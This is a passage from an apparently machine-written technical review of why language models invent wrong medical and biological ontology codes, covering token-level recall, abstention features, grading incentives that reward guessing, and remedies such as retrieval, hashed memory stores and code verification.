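Suppose instead that a model has stored nine codes out of ten and writes those perfectly. For the remaining code, it gets the three leading zeros right and picks the other four digits at random. The share of all digits that it gets right is

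0.9 + 0.1 × (3 + 4 × 0.1)/7 ≈ 95%.

The accuracy per digit is the same as before, but the model now gets 90% of whole codes right, because nearly all its errors are in the codes it never stored.

GPT-4's errors on the Gene Ontology look more like this second case. In Bombieri and colleagues' test, it got 12.7% of the codes right. If each digit had failed independently, that rate would imply an accuracy of about 74% per digit, and the wrong codes would have had about two wrong digits on average. They needed 3.8 corrections on average, too many for most of the wrong codes to be slips in the right code.

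Some made-up codes look like slips. In most set-ups of Born and colleagues' SNOMED CT test, nearly all the made-up codes had a wrong check digit. If the models had picked digits at random, about a tenth of the codes should have had a correct one by chance. This kind of check digit catches every single-digit error, so the result would make sense if most of the made-up codes were real codes with one wrong digit. Born and colleagues did not test this explanation.

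Models also get the occasional digit wrong when they copy. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models repeated strings of digits under conditions meant to imitate human memory. In one condition, 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% for people. The models often reproduced a whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, such as 67268827499 for 67260827499. The digits after the mistake were right, probably because the model could still find them in the prompt, which it can't do when it recalls a code from its weights.

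### How the first tokens determine the rest

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied how models write answers of several tokens. They used a tool that converts the vector at any layer into a ranking of tokens, and noted the first layer at which the token that the model eventually wrote reached the top. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, this happened at these layers on average when the answer was right:

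| Part of the answer | Layer |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

The first token is the hardest because it determines most of the answer. Asked where the Statue of Liberty is, a model that has written "New" can easily continue with "York" and "City". Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may also have to anticipate the later tokens before choosing the first, which would explain why the first token of a longer answer takes more layers to predict.

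The difficulty is probably distributed differently in an HPO code, because its first chunk is the easiest to guess. Picking one code from the whole ontology takes 14.2 bits of information. If the codes that start with 000 are spread evenly over the possible endings, the chunks of ataxia's code contribute roughly:

- 1.6 bits for 000, since about a third of all codes begin this way;
- 10 bits for 125, one of about 1,000 possible chunks;
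- 2.7 bits for the final 1, one of six or seven digits in use after a typical middle chunk.

The middle chunk therefore contains most of what a model has to recall, and writing 000 first hardly helps the model recall it. Qwen's tokenizer spreads the same information over four digits, so the model has more chances to go wrong but fewer options at each digit. Nobody seems to have repeated Gupta and colleagues' measurements on codes to see where the work is concentrated.

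If the model gets the middle chunk wrong, no final digit can make the code correct. The code for tremor, another movement disorder, is HP:0001337, which Llama 3 splits into 000 · 133 · 7. Suppose a user asks about ataxia and the model gives the correct middle chunk, 125, a probability of 45% and 133 a probability of 40%. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to these probabilities, it will write 133 in four cases out of ten.

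The model chooses the last digit based on the question and the tokens it has already written. The word "ataxia" may still make a 1 more likely, but 000 · 133 makes a 7 more likely if the model has stored the code for tremor. If the model writes 7, the answer is a real code for the wrong sign. If it writes 1, the answer mixes two codes and may match an unrelated term or nothing. A small difference in probability at the middle chunk can therefore lead to an answer that looks like a firmly stored mistake.

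A wrong start doesn't necessarily make the later tokens harder to produce. Gupta and colleagues also examined wrong answers, such as "New York" for the capital of the United States. In two-token answers, the second token still reached the top of the ranking at an earlier layer than the first, and in three-token answers so did the third. The first token of these wrong answers also no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer did. If codes behave like these names, a model that has written 133 by mistake may produce the final 7 as easily as it would have produced the 1 after 125.

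## Why the model fills in a value instead of abstaining

A model that cannot recall the HPO code for ataxia could truthfully write "I don't have that code". Gaps in memory and failed lookups explain why the code it writes is wrong, but not why it writes one. One reason models supply a code anyway is that they have learned what HPO codes look like far better than they have learned most of the codes.

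### The form of the answer

Ordinary text almost always continues "The HPO code for ataxia is HP:" with a digit and almost never with an admission of doubt. A model trained to continue such text can assign nearly all the probability to digits while having little information about which digit comes next. If the model is going to abstain, it usually has to do so before it writes "HP".

Even at the start of an answer, writing one token at a time favours giving a code over abstaining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has no information about ataxia's code. It gives a 30% probability to a first token that leads to "I don't know" and 70% to "HP", which begins all 18,988 codes, each equally likely. "I don't know" is then about 8,000 times as likely as any single code. But the software chooses only the first token at this step, and "HP" has the combined probability of all the codes. If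 the software always picks the most likely token, the model will give a code every time.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers were in the requested format, but they were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi instructed the model to return only the code, without adding "if you know". Their results therefore show how many codes a model can recall, but not how often it would invent one for a user who would accept "I don't know".

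In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginnings of lists that nobody could complete truthfully. One prompt introduced a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, a made-up artist, and ended with "1." The Pythia models, which had no chat training, never abstained. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output of models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones. The smaller models repeated themselves more often.

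Models seem to get better at inventing plausible answers as they improve. On questions with real answers, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself early in training. Later it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Chat training usually increased invented answers further, though Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject. A numbered list of 25 items pushes a model unusually hard to continue, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

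Ivgi and colleagues warn that a model's token probabilities may not reveal that it is guessing, because once it has started to make something up, the tokens that continue it may become very likely. For example, the last digit of a code may get a high probability even when the middle chunk is wrong.

### Recognising the subject

Chat training teaches many models to abstain sometimes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continued plain text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although it had no information about such a person. When a user asked in a chat what sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of an athlete with that name.

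Researchers traced this difference to features, which are directions in a model's vectors that respond to a recognisable property of the text. One group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku makes an apology more likely and appears to be active by default in any chat. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, so the model can answer that Michael Jordan played basketball. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

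This arrangement can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model refused to name a paper even though no features had been suppressed.

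The code for ataxia is a similar case. "Ataxia" is a familiar word, and a model can say a lot about the condition, so the word could switch off the refusal even if the model has never stored the code. But this account is incomplete, because the researchers had to change the features far more than they normally vary, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

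Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's vector into a few active features out of many thousands. They scored each feature by

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it),

and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. The best features worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs alike. One responded to the film "12 Angry Men", and another to the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

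The researchers then added the unknown-entity feature to the smaller model's vectors. Its chat version refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and strengthening the feature could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, a later study, also found that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

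In this experiment, Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. By this definition, ataxia would be known if the model got two other facts about it right, even if it always got the code wrong. The features show whether the model has information about the subject, but answering a question about a code requires one particular piece of that information.

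The researchers also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong, measured after the model had read the whole question. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best feature in an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters distinguished them about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore have some information about whether its answer is reliable, but this signal is much weaker than the one for familiar names.

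Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same people. The study asked four Polish language models to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 made-up ones in a single sentence. At every size, a simple classifier could separate the famous names from the made-up ones almost perfectly by looking at the model's internal activity before it answered. Accuracy on the famous athletes varied much more:

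| Model size | Fully correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Strict grading required all five of a model's answers about an athlete to be right, and it sometimes penalised answers that were merely cut off. But the small models mostly failed by identifying the athlete correctly and then adding an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A good description of ataxia with the wrong code likewise combines a correct gist with a false detail.

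The four models refused only twice in 2,520 responses, although a third of the questions were about people who did not exist. All four had a signal for unfamiliar names, but it hardly affected what they wrote. Evidently, such a signal leads a model to abstain only if training connects it to abstaining.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested models on questions about pairs of scientists and found lower error rates when at least one of the two was among the most famous 1%. For one GPT model, the rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. Models usually have more facts about famous people, so familiarity with a subject is a reasonable guide to whether they can answer a typical question. But it is a poor guide for codes, because models often lack them even when the subject is famous.

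A model may also have no internal marker for making things up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search through 32,768 features of one small model. A single feature produced the word "As", which began the model's refusals. The search found no equivalent feature for wrong answers. The strongest features for those reflected the topic and wording of the question. In that model, at least, made-up answers seem to come from the ordinary process of answering.

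### Grading that rewards guessing

If training can teach a model to abstain, developers could presumably teach it to do so more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

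while abstaining scores 0. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore beats abstaining. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance, and Kalai and colleagues point out that over thousands of questions a model that guesses will look better than one that admits uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false statements.

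Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for three answers, compared with 0 for abstaining.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | t = 50% (lose 1 point) | t = 75% (lose 3) | t = 90% (lose 9) |
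|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, such as a code guessed from 100 candidates | 0.01 | −0.98 | −2.96 | −8.90 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want to add such thresholds to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others. Stating the threshold also makes the grading fair, because otherwise a model that often abstains and one that rarely does might each be best under a different hidden penalty.

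The calculation shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much these tests influence training. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different grading schemes to find out. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they hold test designers partly responsible. Developers can still train for caution and accept a slightly lower score.

Guessing the codes themselves also gains too little to shape a model's behaviour, since a random guess among all HPO codes would add an average of 0.00005 points. Guessing works much better on multiple-choice tests, where a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. If grading explains invented codes, models probably pick up a general habit of answering on questions where guesses often succeed, then apply it to questions where guesses almost never do.

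Grading also can't be the original cause. The Pythia models had no chat training that could have rewarded guessing, yet they never abstained from completing impossible lists. Grading better explains why later training hasn't removed the habit.

A model also has fewer ways to be cautious with exact identifiers, because it can't give an approximate version of a code like HP:0001251 the way someone unsure of a birthday can say "sometime in autumn".

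### When a request for an exact value prompts caution

In a large test of made-up subjects, many models invented exact values less readily than descriptions, contrary to what these pressures suggest. For the test, *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 names of things that do not exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real names. They removed any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted a hallucination whenever a model answered as though the thing were real.

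| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it is | Asked for a date | Asked for a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

All six models invented dates less often than meanings. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because a date question allows a narrower range of plausible answers than a question about meaning. In keeping with this, models also hallucinated more when asked about a term's uses or its relation to other terms.

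The names may explain part of the difference. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "levamisole dermatitis" has an obvious reading even if nobody has used the phrase. A confident explanation counts as a hallucination in the test, but the model may have inferred it sensibly from the words. The name gives no such clue to a date. Questions about when a term originated are also odd, and many real terms have no clear date. If a model replied that a made-up disease has no specific date of discovery, Jung and Gonen would count this as a form of abstention even though the reply treats the disease as real.

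The pattern is not universal either. On smaller samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented dates for 38% of made-up events, works and places, and descriptions for 32%. The figures for Qwen 3 32B were 33% and 24%. Larger models were sometimes less cautious. Llama 3.3 70B supplied dates for 16% of these names, compared with 1.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Llama's low rates may partly reflect general caution, because it also abstained relatively often on real subjects.

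The wording of a question can override information that the model has. Jung and Gonen tested GPT-OSS 20B, set to a low level of reasoning, on made-up terms. When they asked whether a term existed, the model wrongly said yes only 4% of the time, but when they asked for a date, which implies that the term exists, it gave one 55% of the time.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, offer another explanation of when models hold back. They asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up people, companies, stars and other subjects, using 15 kinds of question. For each kind, they fitted a linear formula like Hernandez and colleagues' to real facts, and measured how much closer its prediction came to the answer's vector o than the subject's vector s did:

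Δcos = average of [cos(predicted o, o) − cos(s, o)].

The better the formula worked, the more often the models invented answers about made-up subjects, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. As in Rohweder and colleagues' test, the formula worked better for the countries of landmarks than for fathers or chief executives. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula lets a model produce a plausible country for any landmark, including one that doesn't exist. When no such formula is available, the model is more likely to refuse.

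When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were right more often where the formula worked well. A question about someone's father would therefore tend to produce more refusals when the person was made up, but more errors among the answers when the person was real. Models might similarly be cautious about giving exact codes for unfamiliar conditions but confidently give wrong codes for familiar ones such as ataxia.

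None of the 15 kinds of question asked for a number or a code, and codes might not follow the same pattern. A linear formula would probably do badly on codes, so under that pattern the model should refuse more often. But HPO codes have a fixed format, so a model can write a plausible one without any formula. Researchers could test this by asking a model for the codes of real and made-up symptoms and letting it abstain.

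Jung and Gonen's results also apply better to rare things than to well-known ones. Across 64 combinations of model and question, abstention on made-up names correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real names, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. So a model that declines to give a date for a nonexistent festival may still give a false code for a well-known condition such as ataxia.

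### How often recent models abstain

Abstention rates differ enormously even between models with similar accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, of the questions it answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, losing 1 for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |

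The last two rows are calculated from the first three. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini was still wrong more often than right when it answered, so under the mildest penalty it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Newer models still vary in how often they abstain. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, abstained on 86% of questions about the dates of made-up terms but only 58% of questions about their meanings, when it should have abstained on all of them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, found that some models often answered "unknown" while others always wrote a confident biography.

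*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models from late 2026 on public figures and made-up names. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of the made-up people, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 5%. Gemini recognised nearly 99% of the real figures but gave the right country of residence for only 88% of those it recognised.

An abstention can also contain invented details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that their test had counted as abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 17% of them. They also asked Mistral 7B where the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" took place. It replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a different collision at Los Angeles International Airport and dated it to November 1, 2017.

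## What reduces the errors, and what each remedy shows about the cause

Each remedy for wrong codes changes only one part of the process, so whether it works is evidence about the cause. For example, if a model gives the right code for ataxia once the code is in its prompt, it had not misunderstood the word "ataxia". Extra training on the codes and longer thinking can also help, but with either, the model still answers from memory.

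### Putting the code in the prompt

Hier and colleagues tested how a shortlist of 20 HPO terms and codes helps GPT-4o and other models label neurological phrases. A search program built the shortlist from the terms whose vectors were closest to the phrase's vector. An answer counted as right only if both the term and the code were right.

| Method | Right |
|---|---|
| Search program alone, taking the closest term | 69% |
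| GPT-4o mini, from memory | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from memory | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the shortlist | 88% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 62% |
| GPT-4o, with the shortlist | 85% |

When the models had to recall the codes from memory, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 11 points below GPT-4o. With the shortlist, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, so it evidently could interpret the phrases well enough and had mainly lacked the codes.

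The language model also improved on the search program's ranking. For "bilateral foot drop", the search program ranked "bilateral clubfoot" first, but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "foot drop". *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* likewise reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the best specialised tools when the prompt contained a preselected part of the ontology.

Garcia and colleagues measured an even larger gain on 77 case reports. Retrieval raised Llama 3 70B's F1 score, which penalises both wrong codes and missed ones, from 0.12 to 0.80. But when a phrase exactly matched an entry in the database, the software assigned the code directly, so some of the improvement didn't come from the model.

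*Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 437 Portuguese expressions from primary care. The models had to choose a code from ICPC-2, a classification for family doctors, after seeing between 10 and 200 search results. Most models invented almost no codes. The researchers suspect that the search results were the reason, but they did not test this. The low rate may also reflect how easy valid ICPC-2 codes are to guess. Each code is a letter and two digits, such as A03 for fever, and about 1,300 of the 2,600 possible combinations are in use. Born and colleagues' SNOMED CT test is better evidence that search results reduce invented codes, because the models in that test almost stopped inventing codes when they chose from retrieved candidates.

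De Almeida and colleagues scored the answers by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts right codes, FP wrong codes, and FN blank answers where the search had found a right code. If a model always answers and gets a share p right, this becomes 2p/(1 + p), which is higher than p.

| Method | F1 | Share right, if it always answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search results | 0.43 | 27% |
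| First search result, with no language model | 0.80 | 67% |
| Best model with search results | 0.87 | 78% |

Giving GPT-4o search results raised its score by 0.27 to 0.31, to about 0.70–0.74. By these figures, it still did worse than a program that always took the first result. Putting the right code in the prompt removes the need to remember it, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

### How a model copies a code

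Models copy text largely with attention heads called induction heads. An induction head finds where the latest tokens appeared earlier in the text and makes the token that followed them there more likely to come next. If the prompt contains "ataxia HP:0001251" and the model has written "HP:000", the head finds the earlier "HP:000" and raises the probability of "125".

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, examined four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that some heads copy whole words by meaning instead of copying individual tokens. They identified the heads that copy tokens by measuring how much each head raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence. They identified the heads that copy meanings by measuring how much each head, acting before the first token of a word, raised the probability of that word's second token.

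They then disabled each group in turn. Without its token heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense sequences, but it could still copy English words and translate. Without its meaning heads, it got worse at translation and synonyms but copied nonsense as well as before. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads and had the model copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia were less clear.

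A model can therefore keep the gist of a text and lose its exact wording even when the text is in the prompt. HP:0001251 has no meaning that would help a model reproduce its digits, so the model presumably has to copy them token by token. Feucht and colleagues tested nonsense sequences, which are similar to codes, but did not test codes themselves.

Matching the latest tokens works only if they match just one place in the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists seizure as HP:0001250 and ataxia as HP:0001251. Once the model has written HP:000125, those tokens match both entries, so the model needs the name to get the last digit right.

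Experiments with repetitive text show this weakness in an extreme form. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly but often fail on long runs of the same letter. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, when asked to copy 300 identical characters, wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

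Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied strings made up of two symbols and lists of 200 to 500 measurements. All three models miscopied a substantial share of these inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. The researchers also built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and changing some symbols at random. The models copied these strings correctly less often when more of the repetition was left intact.

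A single HPO code is much shorter than these strings, and copying it is closer to copying random text, which models do well. Long lists of numbers are riskier. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had 11 open-weight models copy lists of 28-digit decimals into a program. With 100 numbers, gpt-oss 120B copied every list perfectly. Llama 3.3 70B copied 99.67% of the numbers correctly, but only 66.5% of the lists without a mistake. That is close to the 72% expected if errors were independent (0.9967¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72).

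At the same rate of slips, Llama should have copied about 37% of the 300-number lists perfectly, but no model copied any of them perfectly in 2,200 attempts. Many outputs stopped early, and 45% contained none of the numbers. Haque and colleagues could not rule out that a limit on output length caused these failures, so the failures are weak evidence that models get digits wrong when they copy.

Similar entries may also make the right one harder to find. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 50 distracting sentences in the prompt. Accuracy was 100% when none of them resembled the sentence with the answer, 67% with one look-alike, 33% with two, and 0% when all 50 were look-alikes. But the look-alikes apparently differed from the true sentence only in the number, so the question may have been ambiguous. A random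 choice among the matching sentences would then be right 50%, 33% and 2% of the time, and with only 15 trials per result, the reported accuracies are consistent with that. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers better evidence that similarity matters. Reasoning models were less accurate, and reasoned for longer, when distracting text was more similar to the question.

### Storing facts separately

If interference between similar facts causes wrong codes, a memory that keeps each fact at its own address should prevent them. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, propose such a memory, made of records they call Knowledge Objects. Software computes each record's address from its subject and relation:

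address = hash(subject, relation).

A hash function turns text into a number, and even similar texts get unrelated numbers. If these numbers were used as storage addresses, the HPO codes for ataxia and seizure would be stored separately, and neither could alter the other. In a memory that adds all its facts into one matrix, the two codes can interfere.

In a test on 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, hash lookup returned the right fact every time, while similarity search did so 45.7% of the time. A modern Hopfield network, a neural memory closely related to attention, almost never returned the right fact.

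The perfect score is unsurprising, because any lookup table returns the stored value when given the exact key. Producing that key is harder. When frontier models extracted facts from conversations, they named the same relation consistently only 40–70% of the time. "Likes Python" and "prefers Python" have different hashes, so a lookup with one misses a fact stored under the other. Zahn and colleagues also limit their claim to facts that a system stores while in use, so their results do not show that interference causes errors in facts learned during ordinary training.

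Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built a hashed table into the network itself. Their system, Engram, comes from DeepSeek and Peking University. At two of the network's layers, it hashes the last two or three tokens and fetches vectors from the table. Leaving out a small smoothing step, it then updates the residual stream by

h′ = h + αv,

where v comes from the fetched vectors and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that closes when they don't fit the context. The researchers compared Engram with a model of the same size, 26.7 billion parameters, trained on the same text.

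| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA, including many obscure subjects | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BBH, reasoning | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Finding several planted items in a long text | 84.2% | 97.0% |

The table helped much more with finding information in a prompt than with recalling facts, but the model did use it to store facts. With the table switched off, the model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests, compared with 81–93% on reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues caution that switching off a part the model was trained with can itself cause errors.

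Giving a model a separate table for facts evidently isn't enough to improve its recall of obscure ones. One likely reason is that the model has to learn the table's contents during training, just as it learns its ordinary weights, so rare facts are still hard to learn. The table also contains vectors instead of text, so the model still has to turn what it retrieves into the right words or digits.

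Limited-memory language models store the text itself. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced the idea of moving facts into an external database during training. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a more flexible version in *Co-LMLM*. A program marks the facts in the training text, and training doesn't reward the model for predicting them. The model learns to write a marker when it needs a fact. Software then uses the model's vector at that point as a search query, fetches the closest of 240 million snippets from Wikipedia, and inserts it into the text.

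The researchers compared a model with 360 million parameters with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same Wikipedia text.

| Test | Ordinary model | With the fact store | Fact store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, difficult short questions | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| T-REx, completing factual statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

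On SimpleQA Verified, this tiny model did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The store contained only text that the ordinary model had also trained on, so the gain did not come from new information. A fact enters the store word for word after appearing once, whereas a model usually needs many exposures to learn it. This is strong evidence that the ordinary model's main difficulty with these questions was storing and recalling facts.

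The model still had trouble finding the right fact in the store. In a version trained on more web text, most PopQA errors came from fetching the wrong entry, and fewer came from failing to search. The model rarely misused a fact it had fetched. Forcing it to search before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points. None of these tests focused on database codes. Codes might be easier to copy from a snippet than to recall, but just as easy to confuse during the search.

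### Checking codes after the model writes them

Software can check a code's format, its check digit if it has one, whether the code exists, and whether it belongs to the right item. If a model gives HP:0001250 for ataxia, the code has the right format and exists, so only the last check catches the mistake.

The older ten-digit ISBN for books shows how a check digit works. When the digits are multiplied by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, the sum of the results must be divisible by 11. For 0306406152, the sum is 132, or 12 × 11. Changing any single digit breaks the rule, and a random number passes only about one time in 11. But every real ISBN passes, including one for a different book, because the rule relates the digits to each other, not to the title.

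Looking a code up in a registry has the same limit. The table shows the share of wrong codes that a lookup would catch, calculated from the results of Bombieri and colleagues, Born and colleagues, and Garcia and colleagues.

| Model and task | Wrong codes that do not exist |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, Gene Ontology, from memory | 8% |
| GPT-4, ICD-10, from memory | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, SNOMED CT, from memory | 20% |
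| Claude Opus 4.6, SNOMED CT, from memory | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B, HPO, with retrieval | 3% |

In the last case, only 7 of the 256 wrong codes did not exist, while 163 belonged to related terms and 86 to unrelated ones. A registry check would therefore have caught few of the errors that remained after retrieval.

Comparing names catches more errors. If the model has to give the term along with its code, software can look up the code's official name and detect a mismatch, such as "Seizure" where the model wrote "Ataxia". Since the models in Hier and colleagues' study usually got the term right, software could also discard their codes and look up the right ones from the terms.

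Asking the same question several times can expose a guess without a registry. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent answers match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + …

If a model guesses evenly among 100 codes, two of its answers will match 1% of the time. If it gives the same wrong code 80% of the time, they will match at least 64% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good sign that the model is guessing, but agreement doesn't show that the code is right. GPT-3.5 guessed in this way in Bombieri and colleagues' test, where its codes for rare Gene Ontology terms varied between answers.

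Researchers can also look for warning signs inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues' features for unknown entities could flag a made-up disease, but not a wrong code for a familiar one. Their features for predicting errors were less reliable. Such signals may be weaker still for codes. De Almeida and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Lindsey, who found that language models represent medical codes too crudely to distinguish real codes from fake ones.

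### Training a model to abstain

Allowing a model to leave the answer blank when it can't recall a code is not enough to prevent errors. De Almeida and colleagues' prompt told the models to return an empty answer if no search result was good enough. The models rarely did so, and some chose a code even for unintelligible text. Among the wrong answers the researchers analysed, 49% were poor choices from a list that contained a right code. In the other 51%, the list contained no right code, so the model should have left the answer blank.

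Models can be much more cautious than this. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models, the more cautious one gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer right ones. That difference of 2 probably doesn't include all the right answers lost by abstaining, because the models also differ in other ways. If the cautious model recalls facts better, it may have withheld more than 2 right answers per 100 questions.

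When a model is trained to withhold wrong answers, the number of right answers it also withholds depends on how well it can tell the two apart. Suppose a model with GPT-4o's accuracy on HPO codes answers 1,000 questions and gets 88 right and 912 wrong. Training then teaches it to withhold 90% of its wrong answers, but it also withholds 20% of its right ones (both rates are invented).

| | Right codes | Wrong codes | Blank answers |
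|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88 | 912 | 0 |
| After training | 70 | 91 | 839 |

The model gives 821 fewer wrong codes and only 18 fewer right ones, but more than half of the codes it still gives are wrong. Even a good warning signal leaves many errors when most of the original answers are wrong.

Training a model to abstain also adds no codes to its memory. If this training removes many errors and few correct answers, the model must already have had some information about whether its answers were right, and had been answering even when that information pointed to an error.

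| Remedy | Mechanism tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the prompt | Failure to store or recall the code | GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 51% to 88% on HPO terms and codes |
| Hash-addressed records | Interference between similar facts | 100% on 16,309 facts, if the key is exact |
| Lookup table inside the network | Lack of a separate place for facts | Gains of 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA |
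| External store of text | Limits on learning facts in the weights | A small model rose from 0.3 to 21.2 on SimpleQA Verified |
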